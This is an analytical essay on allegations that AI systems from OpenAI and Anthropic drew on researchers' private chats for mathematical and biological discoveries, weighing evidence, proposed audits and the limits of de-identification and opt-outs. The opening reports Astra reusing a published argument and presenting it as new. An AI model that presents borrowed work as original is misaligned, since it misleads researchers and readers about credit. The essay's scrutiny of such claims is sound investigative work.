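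Steven Miller of Yeshiva University complained that the proof of another of the ten results relied on an argument from his 2016 paper and presented it as new. That wouldn't be a leak, since the paper was public. But it suggests that Astra can reuse an argument without identifying the source, so a missing citation to published work is weak evidence that an idea came from private chats. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, and blamed the exaggeration on the company's publicity. OpenAI later corrected its claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

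### Rodríguez Mestre: an enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) appeared on 23 September. It describes how Claude agents, with "only high-level direction from our scientists", found a system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. The system's function is still unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had spent four years studying ARTs, the enzyme system Claude was reported to have discovered. He said they had used Claude regularly for the past three years and had given it important findings. Anadolu Ajansı (2026) relays his account from *The New York Times* and notes that the team hasn't published its findings, in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden şüpheleniyor*. Martínez Ron (2026)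 reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas*.

Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some guidance from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. This denial is broader than OpenAI's first statement because it rules out training on users' input altogether. But as Anadolu Ajansı reports it, the reply doesn't explain how Anthropic checked or which versions of Claude it meant.

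An enzyme system also differs from a proof because it exists in nature. Anyone who searches the same DNA data can find the same genes, so a match between two descriptions of those genes is weak evidence of copying. The evidence would be much stronger if both teams had drawn the same mistaken boundary around a gene, or picked the same few examples from thousands for no obvious reason.

### Five premises

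To conclude that a model leaked an idea from somebody's chats, a person has to accept five premises:

1. The chats contained the idea.
2. The chats, or text derived from them, entered the training data of the model or of an earlier model used to build it.
3. Training left the idea in a form that the model could retrieve.
4. The model used the idea to produce the result.
5. It probably wouldn't have produced the result otherwise.

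A chain of plausible steps can be improbable. If someone gives the first of five premises a probability of 80%, and each later one 80% assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

#### What the chats contained

Buckmaster and Alpöge have the best evidence for this premise, because their drafts still exist and the Codex sessions should have dates. But they proved a forced blow-up for the Euler equations, whereas OpenAI's agents proved an unforced blow-up for Euler and a forced one for the full Navier–Stokes equations. The pair believed they also had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, though they hadn't finished checking it by computer. Their drafts could therefore have given a model an approach to the prize problem, but not the solution.

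Most of the public evidence about the other chats comes from Thom's and Mestre's own descriptions. In all three cases, the researchers could settle the matter by giving dated exports of their chats to a neutral expert. The expert should list the ideas in the chats before reading the company's result, because hindsight makes vague remarks look like predictions. For example, "try a smooth force" and a detailed recipe for building that force are very different content units, and only the recipe would be hard to find in the published literature.

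#### Whether the chats entered training

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Thom reportedly didn't opt out until 29 June, about a month before the Astra announcement, so his earlier chats may have been eligible for training. But not all eligible chats end up in the training data, because a company may use only a small sample or discard long technical sessions as unsuitable.

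The companies' denials count against the premise, but the companies have an obvious interest in the answer, so their records would be better evidence. An auditor would need a dated list of the files used at each stage of training, and would have to search those files by meaning as well as wording, because de-identification or rewriting could have changed the text.

The search also has to cover earlier models. If the company trained an older model on a researcher's chats and then used it to write practice problems for a new one, those problems could pass on the researcher's idea even though the chats never appeared in the new model's training files. If the records rule out both this route and direct training on the chats, the allegation fails and the other premises don't need to be tested.

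#### Whether the idea stayed retrievable

Experiments with planted text provide mixed evidence. Models usually retain little from a single document in pre-training, though they can retain more in fine-tuning. A year of mathematical drafts would explain the same argument many times in different words, much as Hubble's reworded biographies repeat the same facts. However, the planted facts were details such as universities and email addresses, and none of the experiments showed that a model could learn a long proof strategy from a few people's chats.

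The pair's drafts might allow a direct test. Research drafts usually contain material that is left out of the published paper, such as abandoned lemmas, private notation and failed approaches. A tester could take an abandoned lemma from the drafts, write 99 equally plausible alternatives, and check whether the model assigns the real one an unusually high probability. The alternatives would have to be written by someone who could match the pair's style, or the real lemma might score higher because of its style alone.

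For this test, OpenAI would have to use the model versions it was running in early September, without web access. Later models could learn the ideas from the papers the pair published on 7 September. If OpenAI deletes the early September versions, nobody can run the test properly.

#### Whether the model used the idea

A model could have stored the pair's approach and still solved the problem differently. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared different. Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this, and Willison also describes OpenAI's team as using a similar approach. Both sides have now published their proofs, so mathematicians can compare them step by step. They should look for shared choices that the problem left open, and give little weight to shared steps that any such proof would need.

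OpenAI's logs could show more about where the decisive idea came from than the finished proof does. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and they could read a stored copy of the internet. A reviewer could find the first message containing the idea and check what the agent had just read. If it had opened a published paper on forced blow-ups, that paper would be the likely source. If it had read nothing related, the agent might have remembered the idea, but the source could still be published work.

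Every prompt matters too, because a person could have put the idea in any of them. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of them. Buckmaster says OpenAI first showed him one prompt and told him that the model had simply received the problem statement. He says he learned only later in the conversation how much else the team had done. In its announcement, OpenAI describes a more involved process, in which the team gave the agents their own Euler result and used Codex to pass useful insights from one group of agents to another. OpenAI says these later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results.

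#### Whether the model needed it

The most direct test would be to repeat the relevant stage of training without the chats, run the agents again with the same prompts, and compare the success rates. For Navier–Stokes, this would be expensive. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, so ten runs with the chats and ten without would cost $130 million, not counting the training.

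Thom's question would be far cheaper to test. OpenAI put the total token cost of its ten August results at $2,000, an average of $200 each. At that rate, 100 attempts at the non-sofic problem by a model trained on the chats and 100 by a model trained without them would cost about $40,000 in tokens. The real cost might be higher if the $2,000 left out failed attempts, and OpenAI would still have to obtain the second model as a control. If the control model found the same proof about as often as Astra did, that would be strong evidence that the chats made little difference.

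An outsider could try a rougher version with another company's model. That model would need to be about as capable as Astra but have finished training before August, so that it couldn't have read the published solution. If it found the proof, that would show that a model can do so without Thom's ChatGPT sessions, but a failure would show much less because the models differ in many other ways.

### Published work, the rumour and independent derivation

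#### Published work

Buckmaster credits the basic idea of his and Alpöge's approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already constructed blow-ups with rough forces. He and Alpöge extended that work to smooth forces. OpenAI's agents could have started from the same published papers.

Buckmaster reasonably replies that almost nobody else he knew of was trying to reach the prize problem by this route, and that a model given only the problem statement wouldn't be expected to settle on it within days. But the official problem has four versions, labelled A to D, and versions C and D ask for a blow-up and allow a smooth force. OpenAI assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the agents didn't have to guess that forcing was worth trying. The assignment explains the general direction but not any detailed technique that the two proofs may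 share.

#### What a rumour reveals

OpenAI says a rumour prompted its effort. Willison compares this with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to find it with AI agents. The rumour doesn't have to contain any technical detail. People learn from it where to look and, more importantly, that they are likely to find something.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) gives the number of problems still open as six. Naming one of them conveys only about 2.6 bits of information (log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6), but news that it has been solved can be valuable enough to change a company's decision to attempt it. In a hypothetical example, a company values a solution at $50 million, and an attempt would cost $6.5 million. If the company estimates a 1% chance of success, the expected return is $0.5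 million, and it won't try. If a rumour raises that estimate to 30%, the expected return is $15 million, and it will.

OpenAI heard a false rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The pair actually had a result about the Euler equations, which isn't a Millennium Prize Problem. The rumour still led OpenAI to attempt a proof with a capable model, and the attempt succeeded.

The rumour also explains the timing, which is the most suspicious feature of the case. The second group started because it had heard about the first, which is why the two reached related results within three weeks of each other. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned from the chats, since a model trained without them would have been given the same assignment on the same day.

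A method could also spread by rumour. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies all the allegations. If an employee had heard about the method and put it in a prompt, the idea would have reached the model through people rather than through training. The complete prompts and the team's internal messages could show whether this happened.

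#### A very capable model

The best evidence that OpenAI's model could have found the Navier–Stokes proof independently is its result on the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, proved an unforced blow-up, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. This is generally harder than proving a forced blow-up, because zero counts as a smooth force, so any unforced blow-up is also a blow-up under a smooth force. The agents couldn't have copied a finished proof of the unforced result from the pair's drafts, although they might have taken a technique from them.

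The origin of the pair's own proof supports the same conclusion. Buckmaster says a language model generated the version Alpöge first sent him. If models available in August could produce the Euler proof with two experts directing them, it is much less surprising that a stronger model, running as about 10,000 agents, could solve a related problem in September.

These explanations can account for the Navier–Stokes result without the chats, so the chats are unlikely to have made a decisive contribution. They may still have made a small one, such as a technique that saved the agents some time.

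Published work is an even better explanation in Thom's dispute, because he wrote the papers behind Astra's key step. It is a weaker explanation in Mestre's, since neither side has pointed to a published paper that describes the system. The main alternative in that case is that Claude found the genes in DNA data without help. Anthropic's records of the search could show which data the agents examined and why they followed up that system.

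### Removing names and opting out

OpenAI's first statement referred to "de-identified" data. De-identification removes details that connect a text to a person, such as names, addresses and account numbers. It protects people from exposure, but it isn't designed to protect their ideas. Consider an invented message:

> I'm Ana Ruiz, at the University of Lyon. Could we make Bauer's force smooth by adding a small correction at every scale?

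After de-identification, it might read:

> I'm [NAME], at [INSTITUTION]. Could we make Bauer's force smooth by adding a small correction at every scale?

The second message contains the whole idea. A model trained on it could suggest the same correction to a stranger, who would have no way of knowing it came from Ruiz. Removing her name also makes a later complaint harder to check, because the company can no longer find the record by searching for her account.

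De-identification may also fail to hide the author. If only five people work on Bauer's construction, a question about it almost identifies Ruiz. Filtering out the mathematics too would make the message useless for teaching a model mathematics.

Opting out offers better protection because it keeps the whole conversation out of the training data, if the company applies it correctly. It can't remove what a model has already learned from earlier chats, so the date of Thom's opt-out matters. It also covers only one person's account. If Buckmaster had opted out and Alpöge hadn't, drafts that Alpöge pasted into Codex could still have been eligible for training. Likewise, an author's opt-out doesn't cover a confidential manuscript that a referee asks a chatbot to summarise.

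Opting out of training also leaves unclear whether a company can use the data in other ways. Willison complains that AI companies don't explain what it means to use someone's data to "improve model performance". The phrase could cover training on a conversation, using it to write test questions, deciding which skills a model lacks, or studying what customers do. A researcher with unpublished work needs to know which of these uses the opt-out stops.

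### Learning from many chats without training

A company could discover a research direction from its users' chats without training on any of them. Suppose it uses a model to label every conversation by topic, then counts the topics each week and discards the users' names. In July, it counts 12 conversations a week about smooth forces in fluid equations. By late August, it counts 400, and in many of them users ask for help checking a proof by computer.

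Even if no single conversation contains a result, the chart suggests that somebody is close to a proof and shows which approach they are using. An employee who saw it could set a team of agents to work on the same approach the next day. This would be like acting on a rumour, except that the information would come from the researchers' own private chats.

Most of the tests for leaks would miss an idea that reached the agents through the employee's prompt. The model's weights would be the same with or without the chats, so a control model would give the same answers and membership inference would find nothing. The transfer wouldn't count as concept leakage under the working definition, and an opt-out that covered only training wouldn't prevent it.

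Nothing in the companies' or the researchers' accounts shows that this happened in the three disputes. OpenAI's statement that nobody saw the pair's work "through any means" is broad, but it may not cover a topic chart, which isn't exactly their work. Its statement that nobody accessed "specific user data" could be true even if somebody had read summaries covering many users. A more useful denial would be that nobody who chose the problems or wrote the prompts had seen statistics or summaries drawn from users' chats. Access records for those tools could support that denial.

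Companies can limit the risk by counting users instead of conversations and hiding topics with too few users. If the 400 conversations came from four accounts, a rule that hid topics with fewer than 50 users would keep them off the chart. The rule works less well when a whole field is pursuing the same direction. A sudden rise in work on Navier–Stokes by 60 mathematicians would still appear, and that might be enough of a hint for a company with a strong enough model.
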